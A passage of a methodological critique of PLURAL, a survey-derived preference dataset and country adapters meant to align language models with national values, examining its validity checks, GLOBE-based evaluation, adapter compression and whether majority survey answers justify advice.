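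The threshold is more doubtful. Agarwal and colleagues justify it with two Zimbabwean prompts whose similarity is exactly 0.75. In one, someone who looks after elderly parents and the family's land asks whether it is acceptable to put them before military service. In the other, a mother of two who is the only breadwinner asks what to do if the country calls on her to fight. The prompts pose nearly the same dilemma with a different family, though Agarwal and colleagues say they share only a broad topic. The check therefore finds only near-copies, and the same conflict could recur far more often than 3.3% of the time.

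The check also covers only the prompts, so its result would have been just as good if the generator had written 20,000 different scenarios for a country and labelled the responses at random.

### Reading 50 triplets

The manual check is the only one of the four that compares a triplet with the answers of the person it represents. Agarwal and colleagues read ten triplets from each of the five countries and judged that 49 of the 50 followed the respondent's answers. The 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from 89.5% to 99.6%. In a dataset of 410,000 triplets, that would mean roughly 1,500 to 43,000 that don't follow the respondent's answers. The estimate for a single country is even less certain, since ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 72%. Fifty random triplets would also miss about 12 of the 41 question groups.

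The score should also be compared with a baseline that ignores the answers. In a country where 90% of people call religion very important, a generator that always favored religion would agree with 90% of respondents without using anyone's answers. The paper also does not describe the readers as blind to the answers, and a reader who already knows that a woman would never join a strike will easily find that view in her triplet.

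Demographic details appeared in 39 of the 50 triplets checked (78%, with an interval of 65% to 87%). This shows that the generator used the profiles, but not that it used the survey answers. It is also a reason to distrust the country prediction, because the more the profile influences the text, the more it can contribute to the prediction's 78% accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues also noted cultural details that a generic text would lack, such as the Japanese concept of *oyakoko* (devotion to one's parents) and references to Malaysian history. They found some errors too, including Western names in a Malaysian scenario and a cannabis shop in Japan, where marijuana is illegal. Both the details and the errors came from the generators' background information about each country, not from the survey, and a generator could produce them from the country's name alone.

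### Shuffling the answers

The tests in the rest of this section are proposals for PLURAL, although researchers have tried versions of some of them on other data.

One could separate the effect of the profile from that of the answers by swapping answers between countries. For all 500 people, the generator would receive a profile from one country and answers from another, such as a Japanese respondent's profile with a Zimbabwean's answers. The classifier trained on the original triplets would then predict the country from the new ones. If the triplets carry values, it should mostly predict the country the answers came from. If it predicts the profile's country more often, the country check has failed, because its result depended more on the generator's associations with each place than on what people said. Writing 50 triplets per person would take about 55,000 model calls, slightly more than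 PLURAL needed for one country.

A version of the test that takes less work uses the existing triplets. Readers would compare each triplet with two sets of answers, one from its own respondent and one from another person of the same country, sex, age band and education, without knowing which is which. If 98% of triplets fit their own respondent and 90% also fit the other person, the individual's answers account for only eight percentage points. The dataset would fail the test if the difference were no larger than chance, even if almost every triplet fit its own respondent.

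Ahn and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4.1's predictions of how 1,728 people would answer 133 survey items. They subtracted the average human answer to each item from both the predictions and the actual answers, so that predicting the average would not count as success. The squared correlation between the remainders was 4.44%. When they reassigned the predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the figure never rose above 0.036%. The predictions therefore contained some information about individuals, but not much. When GPT-4.1 was given only demographics, the figure was 2.19%, so about half of the 4.44% could be achieved without anyone's earlier answers.

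PLURAL's task is easier because the generator receives the answer it has to express. A correct pipeline should therefore do far better than 4.44%, and a result that low would be poor even if it were statistically significant.

### Correlating the two sets of distances

The distance check becomes much more informative if it keeps track of who is who. Instead of sorting the distances, one can correlate them pair by pair:

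$$r = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\left(D^{\text{survey}}_{ij},\; D^{\text{triplets}}_{ij}\right)$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the distance between persons $i$ and $j$. In the example with Ana, Bruno and Carla, the Wasserstein distance was zero, the best possible value, but this correlation is −0.29.

An ordinary significance test would be wrong because the pairs aren't independent (each of the hundred people belongs to 99 of them). The Mantel test deals with this by randomly reassigning whole sets of triplets among the respondents and recalculating $r$, thousands of times, to see how often the shuffled data give an $r$ at least as high as the real data. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) sets out the steps, along with a "partial" version that controls for a third set of distances. For PLURAL, the third set would be the differences between two people in sex, age, education and town size.

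The test should be run separately for each country. If all 500 people were pooled, a Zimbabwean and a Japanese respondent would be far apart in both datasets, so $r$ could be high even if views were shuffled among people within each country. Using the same question groups for everyone would also help. In a random sample of 50 triplets, one person's average may include divorce while another's does not, which adds noise.

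If $r$ falls within the range of the shuffled results, or drops into it after controlling for demographics, the triplets have lost the differences between individuals. To judge a positive result, one can split each person's triplets into two halves and correlate the distances from one half with those from the other. If the halves correlate only weakly, a low correlation with the survey may be due to noise, and more triplets per person might fix it. If the halves correlate strongly and $r$ is still low, the triplets consistently reflect something other than the survey answers.

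*Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence* (2013), a literature review, reports that the Mantel test is less powerful than newer methods such as distance covariance, which also adjusts for how far each person is from everyone else. Running both would take very little computation. But neither would detect that all the preferred and dispreferred responses had been swapped, because that leaves every distance unchanged.

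### Recovering the original answer

Trying to work backwards from the triplets to the survey would make a swap like that obvious. A blind reader, either a person or a language model, would see the original survey question and the five triplets from one question group, with the preferred responses marked, and then guess the respondent's answer.

*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) did this with personality scores, using the questionnaire results of 290 real people. One model described each person in about 1,000 words, a second used the description to write a life story, and a third read only the story and filled in the questionnaire again. The recovered scores had an average correlation of 0.750 with the real ones. When people take a similar questionnaire twice, the correlation is about 0.89. Scoring the descriptions directly gave 0.882, so most of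 the loss occurred when the second model wrote the story. Testing PLURAL's short Stage 1 responses and full Stage 2 responses separately could show where it loses signal in the same way.

They also tested whether the stories identified people through biographical facts. They removed all such facts from the descriptions and asked models to match each story to one of five descriptions. Two models succeeded about 79% of the time, against 20% by chance. A third, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 95.2%, but it had also been the model that removed the biographical facts, which probably gave it an advantage. A reader for PLURAL should therefore not be one of the three models that wrote the triplets.

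The reader's score should be compared with a good baseline, because a raw score can be misleading. On the American item about wrongly claiming benefits, a reader who always guessed "never justifiable" would be right 53% of the time. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model people's answers to over 500 questions and had it predict their answers in 19 new studies. Its accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 from demographics alone and 0.629 from random answers. The correlation across people showed a clearer difference, at 0.197 for the full record and 0.145 for demographics.

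For PLURAL, the baseline could be a second reader who sees the respondent's profile and the country's percentages for each answer, but no triplets. If the baseline is right a share $b$ of the time and the reader with the triplets (and the same information) a share $a$, then

$$S = \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

is the share of the baseline's errors that the triplets correct. With $b$ at 53% and $a$ at 70%, $S$ is 0.36. A value near zero would mean that the triplets add nothing to what one could guess about such a person, and a negative value could point to swapped labels. One should score the side of the answer separately from the exact step, because a triplet may show that someone disapproves of divorce without showing whether they answered 1 or 4.

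Failing this test would be more conclusive than passing it. If a good reader can't recover which side a person took, a model in training has little chance of learning it. But a language model might pass the test by using stereotypes it shares with the generator, and the respondent might still reject the advice. In the life stories, features such as warmth and vulnerability correlated only weakly (0.18 on average) with the same features in participants' real conversations.

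### Results for each question group and generator

An average over the whole dataset can hide groups of questions that kept none of the survey's signal. In another dataset that Ahn and colleagues analysed, the question-specific differences that a model predicted made up 13.4% of the variation between people on ten policy questions, but only 0.4% on 29 other items. PLURAL's question groups may differ just as much, since some questions, such as "Are men better political leaders?", have an obvious opposing side and others, such as a list of eleven qualities for children, do not.

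The three generators may also differ. In the study of life stories, the choice of generator hardly mattered, as three leading models had average correlations of 0.750, 0.744 and 0.740. But those models wrote from a long description of the person, whereas PLURAL's generators have to interpret a few survey codes.

The 41 question groups and three generators make 123 combinations, so testing 100 triplets from each would require 12,300. A model could read them all, and people could read several hundred to check the model's judgments. The margin of error for each combination would be at most about ten percentage points. At the usual 5% level, about six combinations would look faulty (or surprisingly good) by chance, so a bad result should be confirmed on fresh triplets before anyone acts on it. If a question group fails with all three generators, the survey item probably doesn't convert well and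 should be dropped. If it fails with only one, replacing that generator's triplets would be enough, provided the dataset records which model wrote each triplet.

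## Do models trained on the triplets come closer to the people surveyed?

A model can learn very little from a dataset even if the dataset preserves the survey's signal, so the next test is to train models on it and examine what they write. Agarwal and colleagues trained an adapter for each of five countries, and all five came closer to their country's scores in a separate study of culture. But the adapters are so similar that most of the improvement would probably remain if they were swapped between countries.

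### Five adapters and 900 dilemmas

The five countries were Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and the base model was the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Agarwal and colleagues tested the adapters using GLOBE, a research programme on culture and leadership, because the training data came from the EVS and WVS items and a test on those items would have been too easy. According to the GLOBE Project's *An overview of the 2004 study*, over 17,000 middle managers in 62 cultures answered its questionnaire. Their answers give each country a score on nine dimensions, and these scores make up its GLOBE profile.

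A chatbot's advice has no GLOBE score until someone rates it. Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-GLOBE*, had built a benchmark for this purpose with 900 dilemmas, 100 for each dimension. They wrote ten per dimension themselves and had GPT-4 write the other 90. In one, a manager has to choose between bonuses based on merit and equal bonuses for everyone in the same role. Agarwal and colleagues had each model answer all 900, and GPT-5 Mini rated every answer from 1 to 7 using a description of high and low scores. They then calculated

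$$\text{MAE}(m,c) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\left|\hat{\mu}_{m,d} - \mu_{c,d}\right|$$

where $\hat{\mu}_{m,d}$ is model $m$'s average rating on dimension $d$ and $\mu_{c,d}$ is country $c$'s GLOBE score. An MAE of 1 means that the model is one point away from the country on the average dimension.

GPT-5 Mini agreed closely with two stronger models on 500 answers (weighted kappa of at least 0.92). Agarwal and colleagues did not compare it with human raters because they considered the judging prompt already validated. But Karinshak and colleagues had validated a weighted combination of four models, fitted to human ratings of 144 answers and tested on 72 more. That combination was still off by an average of 0.64 points per answer. Systematic errors of this size would not cancel out over 100 dilemmas, as random ones mostly would. GPT-5 Mini also wrote about a third of the triplets, so it may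 be unusually good at spotting the values that the adapters learned from them.

A deeper problem is that the managers never answered the dilemmas. Their scores come from agreeing or disagreeing with statements about society, while a model's scores come from a judge's rating of its advice, and nobody has shown that a 5 means the same on both scales. If the dilemmas made competition sound unpleasant, every model would score low on performance orientation, whatever its values. This error would be about the same for every country.

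### How much closer did they come?

The adapters reduced MAE by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India) compared with the original Llama, and all five reductions were statistically significant. MAE fell on most of the nine dimensions.

| Dimension | What a high score favours | Average error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Performance orientation | Rewarding achievement | Smaller |
| Power distance | Concentrating power at the top | Smaller |
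| Assertiveness | Being tough with other people | Smaller |
| In-group collectivism | Loyalty to one's family or organisation | Smaller |
| Future orientation | Planning and saving | Smaller |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Relying on rules and routines | Smaller |
| Institutional collectivism | Sharing resources and acting collectively | Slightly smaller, less consistently |
| Gender egalitarianism | Equality between men and women | Almost unchanged |
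| Humane orientation | Rewarding kindness and generosity | Larger |

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that scores for gender egalitarianism hardly moved because matching some countries would require answers that conflict with a model's safety training. Models also start far from the managers on this dimension. In tests by Karinshak and colleagues, American models averaged 6.8, compared with 5.1 for American managers, and Chinese models averaged 6.2, compared with 3.7 for Chinese managers.

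The training does not seem to have damaged the model's general knowledge. The Brazilian adapter, the only one tested, scored 63.7% on the MMLU exam, compared with 63.2% for the original Llama.

The 27.7% improvement is relative to the unmodified model, although the paper's abstract describes it as an improvement over "strong baselines". The other baselines were two prompts and a rival dataset. Naming the user's country in the prompt reduced Llama 3.1 8B's MAE by only 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of these gains was significant. Giving the model the country's nine GLOBE scores, which are effectively the correct answers, often produced no improvement. The model evidently could not turn the scores into advice, though a stronger one might.

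The first prompt was also a weak way to use a country name. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on 101 WVS questions under several kinds of prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's answers were 0.34 away from the average country's. Mentioning the user's country reduced that distance by 0.007, while asking the model to predict how someone from the country would answer reduced it by 0.073. The prediction prompt also worked best for two of the other three models. A fairer prompting baseline for PLURAL would therefore be to ask Llama what most people in the country would advise.

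The comparison dataset, Community Alignment, contains real human choices but covers only two of the five countries, India and Brazil. Agarwal and colleagues kept only the conversations that participants started, because the instructions encouraged participants to raise topics that reflected their values. This left 53,988 training pairs for India and 32,648 for Brazil, both more than PLURAL had. Training on them helped moderately in India but not in Brazil, so PLURAL's advantage does not come from having more data.

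The results were weaker with other base models. Agarwal and colleagues trained Brazilian adapters for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and MAE fell by 6.7% and 6.0%. Both adapters beat every baseline, even though the researchers had not adjusted the training settings for Qwen. But the gains are less than half of the smallest one for Llama, so Llama's larger gains may depend as much on the model as on the data.

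### How much do the survey answers contribute?

Agarwal and colleagues built a second Indian dataset without the survey answers to test whether those answers matter. They took about 1,300 invented personas that mention India from PersonaHub and ran them through the same two stages with the same three generators. They then trained one adapter on 5,000 of these triplets and another on 5,000 from PLURAL.

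| Training data | MAE for India | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| PersonaHub, 5,000 triplets | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| PLURAL, 5,000 triplets | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| PLURAL, all 18,096 triplets | 0.943 | −27.7% |

This is the best evidence that PLURAL's source material matters, because the two datasets had the same size and style. But the survey supplies questions as well as answers, so PLURAL's triplets had to cover matters such as child-rearing, work and obedience. A generator that starts from a persona can write about whatever suits it. The topics alone could account for some of the difference between 7.0% and 18.1%. Training an adapter on the control proposed earlier for the dataset checks, which has the same profiles and questions but no answers, would show whether they do.

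In the table, an adapter trained on a little over a quarter of the Indian triplets achieved about two-thirds of the reduction achieved with all of them. Adding more triplets from the same hundred people still helped, but with diminishing returns.

### Are the targets "as is" or "should be" scores?

GLOBE gives every country two profiles, one of practices ("as is") and one of values ("should be"). The GLOBE Project's *GLOBE Culture Dimensions, Definitions, and Scale Items* lists the items for each separately. For example, managers say in one item how much their society stresses order at the expense of experimentation, and in another how much it should. Agarwal and colleagues do not state which profile they used.

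The benchmark they adopted uses GLOBE's "should be" scores. Karinshak and colleagues print nine American scores as their human baseline. All nine match the American row in *Appendix 7 Descriptive Statistics GLOBE Values* to two decimals, but they do not match the "as is" scores in *Appendix 6 Descriptive Statistics GLOBE Cultural Practices*.

| Dimension, United States | "As is" | "Should be" |
|---|---|---|
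| Power distance | 4.88 | 2.85 |
| Gender egalitarianism | 3.34 | 5.06 |
| In-group collectivism | 4.25 | 5.77 |
| Performance orientation | 4.49 | 6.14 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 4.15 | 4.00 |

PLURAL's targets are probably "should be" scores too. The gain in performance orientation fits this, because American and Chinese models averaged about 4.5 and 4.4 on the dilemmas. Those averages were already close to the American "as is" score but far below the American "should be" score.

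The choice of profile makes a large difference. Across all nine dimensions, the two American profiles are 1.09 points apart on average, while training brought the Indian model only 0.36 points closer to its target. The profiles also differ in Southern Asia. *Southern Asia cluster* (Gupta, Surie and colleagues, 2002) includes India and Malaysia in this group and describes high power distance as a hallmark of its practices. According to the GLOBE Project's *Southern Asia* page, the same societies want far more performance and future orientation than they have. An adapter that learned to defer to bosses, as many Indian workplaces expect, could move closer to one Indian profile and further from the other.

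"Should be" scores match a values survey better, because values surveys mostly cover what people consider important or right. But these scores describe how middle managers wanted their societies to be in a study published in 2004, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that managers don't represent the whole population. The adapters were trained on data from ordinary people interviewed more than a decade later, and Agarwal and colleagues don't compare the adapters' advice with those people's answers.

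### Would another country's adapter do just as well?

The "should be" profiles have a lot in common, so a model can move closer to many countries at once. The GLOBE Project calls performance orientation universally desirable and power distance universally undesirable. Egypt, Kuwait, Morocco, Qatar, Turkey and the United States all have "should be" scores between 5.4 and 6.1 on performance orientation. A model that starts at 4.5 can get closer to all six just by scoring higher on that dimension.

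Agarwal and colleagues found that their adapters had moved closer together. On average, the GLOBE profiles of two of the five countries are 0.494 points apart, but two adapters are only 0.089 apart, so the adapters kept 18% of the spread between countries. Agarwal and colleagues call this compression and discuss it openly, but they do not work out what it means for the headline result.

For India, the paper gives enough numbers to do so. MAE is a distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. If another country's adapter is 0.089 from the Indian adapter, then

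$$\text{MAE}(\text{other adapter}, \text{India}) \;\le\; 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032$$

The original Llama's MAE for India was 1.304. The Indian adapter lowered it by 0.361, and the other adapter would lower it by at least 0.272. A typical adapter for the wrong country would therefore achieve at least about three-quarters of the Indian adapter's improvement.

The 0.089 is the average distance over all ten pairs of adapters, and the Indian adapter may be farther from the others than most are. At the extreme, the other four would be identical and each would be 0.223 from the Indian adapter, but they would still keep at least 38% of India's gain. Averaged across all five countries, a country's own adapter can't beat the other four by more than 0.089 points, however the distances are distributed among the pairs.

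Even the 0.089 could be mostly noise. Suppose two adapters had the same values, but chance differences in wording made them choose opposite sides on 8% of the dilemmas, moving the rating up or down by four points. Their averages on each dimension would then differ by about 0.09. Training two adapters on the same country's data with different random seeds would show how large this effect is. The five points on the plot of the profiles are so close together that they are weak evidence for Agarwal and colleagues' interpretation that the adapters moved in the right country-specific directions.

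After training, the Indian adapter was still 0.943 from India's profile, almost twice the typical distance between two countries. Copying the scores of Japan or Brazil would probably have given a closer match. This suggests that much of the error comes from something common to all the countries, such as Llama's default values or the mismatch between the dilemmas and the managers' questionnaire.

Agarwal and colleagues do not report how each adapter scored against the other countries' profiles, although they already have all the data needed. Five adapters and five countries make 25 values of MAE, from which one can calculate

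$$G = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{a \neq c}\text{MAE}(a,c) \;-\; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c}\text{MAE}(c,c)$$

where $a$ is the country whose adapter one tests and $c$ is the country one compares it with. If $G$ is close to zero, the adapters learned a common shift and not their countries' values. There are 120 ways to pair five adapters with five countries, so if the correct pairing had the lowest total error, this would happen by chance only once in 120 times. The comparison is worth making because adapters can do surprisingly well on the wrong country, as the Spanish one did in the experiment by Adilazuarda and colleagues.

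For the Qwen tests, Agarwal and colleagues chose Brazil because its profile is further from the world average than India's, which was meant to prevent a model from succeeding just by drifting towards that average. Depending on where the model starts, though, a shift away from Llama's or Qwen's defaults could still bring it closer to both Brazil and the world average.

### What did people in India, Brazil and Japan prefer?

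Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 evaluators through Prolific. Each read ten dilemmas, each with two responses, and decided which response was more typical of values commonly held in their country. They did not know which model had written each response. The table shows the estimated probability that an evaluator chose the PLURAL adapter's response.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
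|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama (104 evaluators) | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment adapter (72 evaluators) | 0.62 | 0.52 | Not tested | 0.57 |

The two Brazilian results and the overall result against Community Alignment are not significantly different from 0.5. The results for India and Japan against the original Llama are clear, and unlike MAE, they do not depend on GLOBE's scale or on GPT-5 Mini's ratings of individual responses.

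For each comparison, people saw the 36 dilemmas on which GPT-5 Mini's ratings of the two models differed most. Agarwal and colleagues' selection made the differences visible without favouring either side in advance, but it covers only 4% of the benchmark. The adapters' success rate of 0.66 therefore applies to the dilemmas where they differ most from the original model. On an average dilemma the two responses are presumably more alike, so evaluators would have less reason to prefer either.

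The evaluators were not typical of their countries. Of the 68 Indians, 53 were men and 52 were under 30, and 57 of the 75 Brazilians were men. The Japanese group was older and more balanced, but had only 33 people. Agarwal and colleagues tried to limit the effect of this skew by asking evaluators about their country instead of their own views. One Japanese evaluator distinguished the two, writing that Japanese society emphasises harmony and unity while they personally cared more about individual expression.

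This wording has a weakness, since a response can seem typical of a country because it fits a cliché. In a dilemma about planning a family reunion, a baseline model suggested a recurring date and the adapter suggested a WhatsApp group. An Indian evaluator called the WhatsApp idea "quintessentially Indian". It is a good cultural detail, but both responses reflect the value of keeping the family together. The evaluators also said which response fitted their own values, but the paper does not report those answers because the sample was too small to represent a population. They would still be worth seeing, because the triplets are meant to capture what a person would prefer to hear and this was the only question about that.

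Indian and Japanese evaluators may have preferred the adapters only because they sounded less American than Llama. Showing Indian evaluators responses from the Indian and Japanese adapters side by side would test this. If they chose the Indian adapter's response about half the time, the evaluators' preference over Llama would be for something all the adapters had learned.

### Why does preference training move values only part of the way?

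Some of the compression probably comes from disagreement within countries, but the training method also matters. When Agarwal and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate the preferred responses and ignores the dispreferred ones, the adapters kept 23% of the spread between countries after one pass through the data and 30% after two. The triplets therefore contain more differences between countries than DPO extracted. However, the paper reports only how far apart the SFT adapters were, and a greater distance is an improvement only if each adapter moved towards its own country.

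Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models' values through both kinds of training. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. SFT changed these stances quickly. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of the increase came in the first tenth of the run. Neither WildChat nor the other SFT dataset in the study was meant to teach values.

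Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' stances much less. On abortion, immigration and climate change, DPO moved no stance by more than 0.13. Another method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27, so the paper's description of "minimal to no" drift is a little too strong. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the data. The preferred and dispreferred responses mostly took the same stance and differed in style or length, so the pairs contained little information about values.

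To test this explanation, they had a model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts, producing pairs much like PLURAL's. DPO now had a large effect. Training the model to prefer the supportive responses raised the probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. When they reversed the labels, the model moved towards opposition but did not adopt it as its main stance. Preference training can therefore change values if the pairs differ in values, but it works best in a direction the model already favours.

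Bhatia and colleagues explain the asymmetry by saying that DPO's training signal is strongest when the preferred response is already likely. The loss function doesn't obviously work that way, since every triplet starts with the same weight. A simpler explanation is that DPO multiplies the odds of a stance. If training multiplies them by nine, a stance that starts at 50% ends at 90%. The same increase takes a stance from 10% to only 50%, so the model still doesn't favour it.

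This would also explain much of the compression in PLURAL. All five adapters start from the same Llama, whose defaults are probably far from what many respondents in Zimbabwe or India believe. One pass through the data moves each adapter some way from those defaults, but they still account for most of its answers. Training for longer or starting with SFT might separate the adapters further, but SFT would first require removing the phrases that tell users what position they have taken.

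Changing $\beta$ is less certain to help. In theory, a lower $\beta$ lets a model move further from its starting point, but Bhatia and colleagues report that smaller values kept their models closer to it. Both could be true, because the theory describes the end point of training, while $\beta$ also affects how strongly each triplet changes the model at the beginning, which may matter more in a run that stops early. PLURAL did not compare its value of 0.1 with others, but a small search would take little compute.

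### Flipping the same pairs for each country

Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues trained their country adapters on a much simpler dataset and tested them more thoroughly. They began with the Global Preferences Survey (GPS), which has national scores for trust, risk taking, patience, altruism, positive reciprocity (returning favours) and negative reciprocity (punishing unfairness). Language models wrote 658 scenarios with two responses each, one intended to express more of a trait than the other.

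All countries share these 658 pairs, and only the labels differ. If a country's score on the trait is zero or higher, the response that shows more of the trait is preferred. If the score is negative, the labels flip. For example, a student who once received free tutoring must decide whether to review the tutor's project carefully or give it a quick look. Argentina scores 0.16 on positive reciprocity, so its preferred response is the careful review, as it would be for a country that scored 1.6.

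Under this method, every American label is the reverse of the Mexican one, because the United States is non-negative on all six traits and Mexico is negative on all six. Three pairs of countries have identical labels (Mexico and Russia, India and Greece, and Indonesia and Egypt), so the 16 countries in the study have only 13 different sets. On the other hand, the texts are the same for every country, so the generator can't add national stereotypes to them, a problem that is hard to rule out in PLURAL. Any systematic difference between adapters has to come from the labels.

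Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues used the same base model and $\beta$ as PLURAL. They trained each adapter on 526 pairs, then tested it on WVS questions without naming the country in the prompt. They recorded the probability of each answer code, such as 1 for "trust completely", and averaged the results over nine items about trust. They used four criteria to assess how far the training signal carried over to the answers.

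| Criterion | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label recovery | The adapter's preferences and the labels on unused pairs | 81.9% correct, all traits |
| Anchor transfer | The adapters' WVS answers and the GPS scores | 0.74 for trust (0.44 to 0.88) |
| Human coherence | People's WVS answers and the GPS scores | 0.39 for trust (−0.18 to 0.79) |
| Human agreement | The adapters' WVS answers and people's | 0.32 for trust (−0.22 to 0.77) |

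The last three results are rank correlations across the 16 countries, with 95% intervals.

Label recovery shows that training worked. In 94.2% of the pairs not used for training, the adapter raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, although in some of these pairs the other response was still more likely.

Anchor transfer is more impressive because the questionnaire does not resemble the training scenarios. The adapters for the seven countries with a non-negative trust score were all more trusting than those for the nine countries with a negative score. With 13 distinct sets of labels, this perfect split would occur by chance about once in 1,700 times. Prompting the original Llama with the country's name instead of using an adapter gave a correlation of −0.07, although the researchers could not confirm that the two runs used identical settings.

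The figure of 0.74 sounds as if the adapters had also learned roughly how trusting each country is, but they had no way to learn that from the labels. Suppose the adapters separate the seven from the nine perfectly and rank the countries at random within each group. The expected correlation is then the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups,

$$\frac{9\,(5-8.5)^2 + 7\,(13-8.5)^2}{340} = \frac{252}{340} = 0.74$$

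where 5 and 13 are the groups' average ranks, 8.5 is the overall average, and 340 is the total variation in 16 ranks. The result is what one would expect from adapters that learned the sign of each country's score and nothing else.

Agreement with people's answers is much less certain. Its interval runs from −0.22 to 0.77, so Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues call it unresolved. Human coherence, the correlation between the two surveys, helps to explain why this agreement couldn't have been very high. It is 0.39, so adapters that ranked the countries exactly as the GPS does would have reached only that correlation with people's WVS answers. Across all 42 countries that the surveys share, human coherence is 0.35. One reason may be that the WVS trust items include confidence in churches and parliament, which is not the same as trusting a stranger.

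Other traits transferred less reliably. The correlations with the GPS were 0.59 for positive reciprocity, 0.52 for risk taking, 0.29 for altruism and 0.01 for negative reciprocity, and none of these traits had a correlation above 0.26 with people's answers. For patience, there were two candidate items, but among real people one correlated with the GPS at −0.56 and the other at 0.62, so no adapter could have matched both.

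The adapters also did not reproduce how answers are distributed within countries, although they ordered the countries by trust better than the other methods did. Matching the human responses would have required moving an average of 48.7% of an adapter's probability to other answers, compared with 46.2% for the original Llama and 36.9% for the original Llama with a country name.

Much of what the four criteria require has not been tested for PLURAL. Agarwal and colleagues do not report accuracy on the triplets they held back from training. They also do not test whether the adapters answer new questions as the surveyed population would, or whether countries' survey answers agree with their GLOBE profiles, which could be checked without a model. MAE is closest to the fourth criterion, but it measures how near an adapter is to a country, not whether the adapters put the countries in the right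 order.

### Do questionnaires describe how a model behaves?

The sign-labelling study measured the adapters with a questionnaire, and a model's questionnaire answers can be a poor predictor of the advice it gives. PLURAL's evaluation avoids this weakness.

Song and colleagues ranked Schwartz's ten values for each of eight open models in two ways, first from the model's answers to standard questionnaires and then from how likely it was to produce particular responses to everyday requests. Two versions of the same questionnaire gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74. The rankings from everyday responses correlated with those from the two versions at only 0.31 and 0.28. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the everyday responses than in the longer version of the questionnaire.

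The everyday responses came from Value Portrait, whose value tags are partly accidental, and this noise alone would lower the correlations. But Song and colleagues also found reason to distrust the questionnaires, whose items contain obvious clues about the value they measure. A model can recognise the topic and answer in a consistent and socially desirable way. When the researchers reworded the items to hide the topic, the models' answers became less consistent, and in the everyday responses the consistency disappeared.

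Karinshak and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave models both the GLOBE questionnaire and the dilemmas. American models averaged 2.3 on performance orientation in the questionnaire and 4.5 in the dilemmas. On gender egalitarianism, they averaged 3.8 and 6.8. Some models simply preferred one end of the scale. The Chinese model GLM-4, for instance, gave high ratings on every dimension. A scoring error may explain part of the gap. In the paper's sample item, 1 means "strongly agree", and the paper doesn't mention reversing such answers. The American models' low scores on performance orientation could then mean that they agreed with statements in favour of performance.

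PLURAL's dilemmas are therefore a better test than a questionnaire, but the GLOBE targets are a poor substitute for the people surveyed. Researchers could keep the dilemma format and use the national survey answers as targets instead. They would train each adapter on 31 of the 41 question groups, write dilemmas from the other ten, and check whether the adapters' advice puts the countries in the same order as the survey answers. If the test covered all 20 countries in the dataset instead of five, an adapter that had only learned to sound less American would be unlikely to pass.

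## Should a model give the answers a national survey reports?

An adapter could match its country's survey answers perfectly and still give bad advice. Measuring error cannot settle whether a chatbot should recommend what most people in a country believe, and Agarwal and colleagues leave that decision to other researchers and developers.

### The case for national samples

Chatbots' answers already reflect values that most of the world had little influence over. Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers cluster in the secular, self-expressive corner of the cultural map, and a developer who ignores survey data keeps those defaults.

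Paid raters do not represent the rest of the world well. PRISM recruited people from 75 countries, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that over 40% of them came from the United States or Britain. PRISM included nine Indians, nine Japanese, one Brazilian, one Malaysian and no Zimbabweans.

Raters' choices also reveal little about values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* examines the reasons PRISM participants gave for their choices in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with a response's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% mentioned accuracy. Values may have influenced some of the other choices, but a developer could not tell which.

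Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, looked for cultural content in data from each stage of training. They found it in 65% of a sample of web text for the first stage, 12% of a set of instructions for fine-tuning, 18% of a preference dataset and under 1% of a reasoning dataset. The drop is probably smaller than it looks, because they tagged whole documents from the web but only the prompts in later datasets, and a long document has more room for a cultural reference. Their definition also covers food and holidays, which are weak evidence of values.

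All this is a good reason to distrust the defaults, but it doesn't show that a national majority's answers should replace them. A developer could instead train a model to present several views or ask users about their own.

### From "most people here believe it" to "you should do it"

Suppose 60% of a country's respondents say that adult children have a duty to care for their parents, and a user there asks whether to take a job abroad. The survey result doesn't imply that the user should stay. Selecting only prescriptive survey items, as Agarwal and colleagues did, doesn't change this, because "most people think one ought to stay" still only describes what those people think, and deriving advice from it requires a further premise.

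For some customs, the right answer depends partly on what the majority thinks. If everyone in a town expects guests to bring a gift, a guest who arrives without one will seem rude, whatever they think of the custom. But values surveys ask about matters such as divorce, bribery and women's right to work, on which a majority can be wrong.

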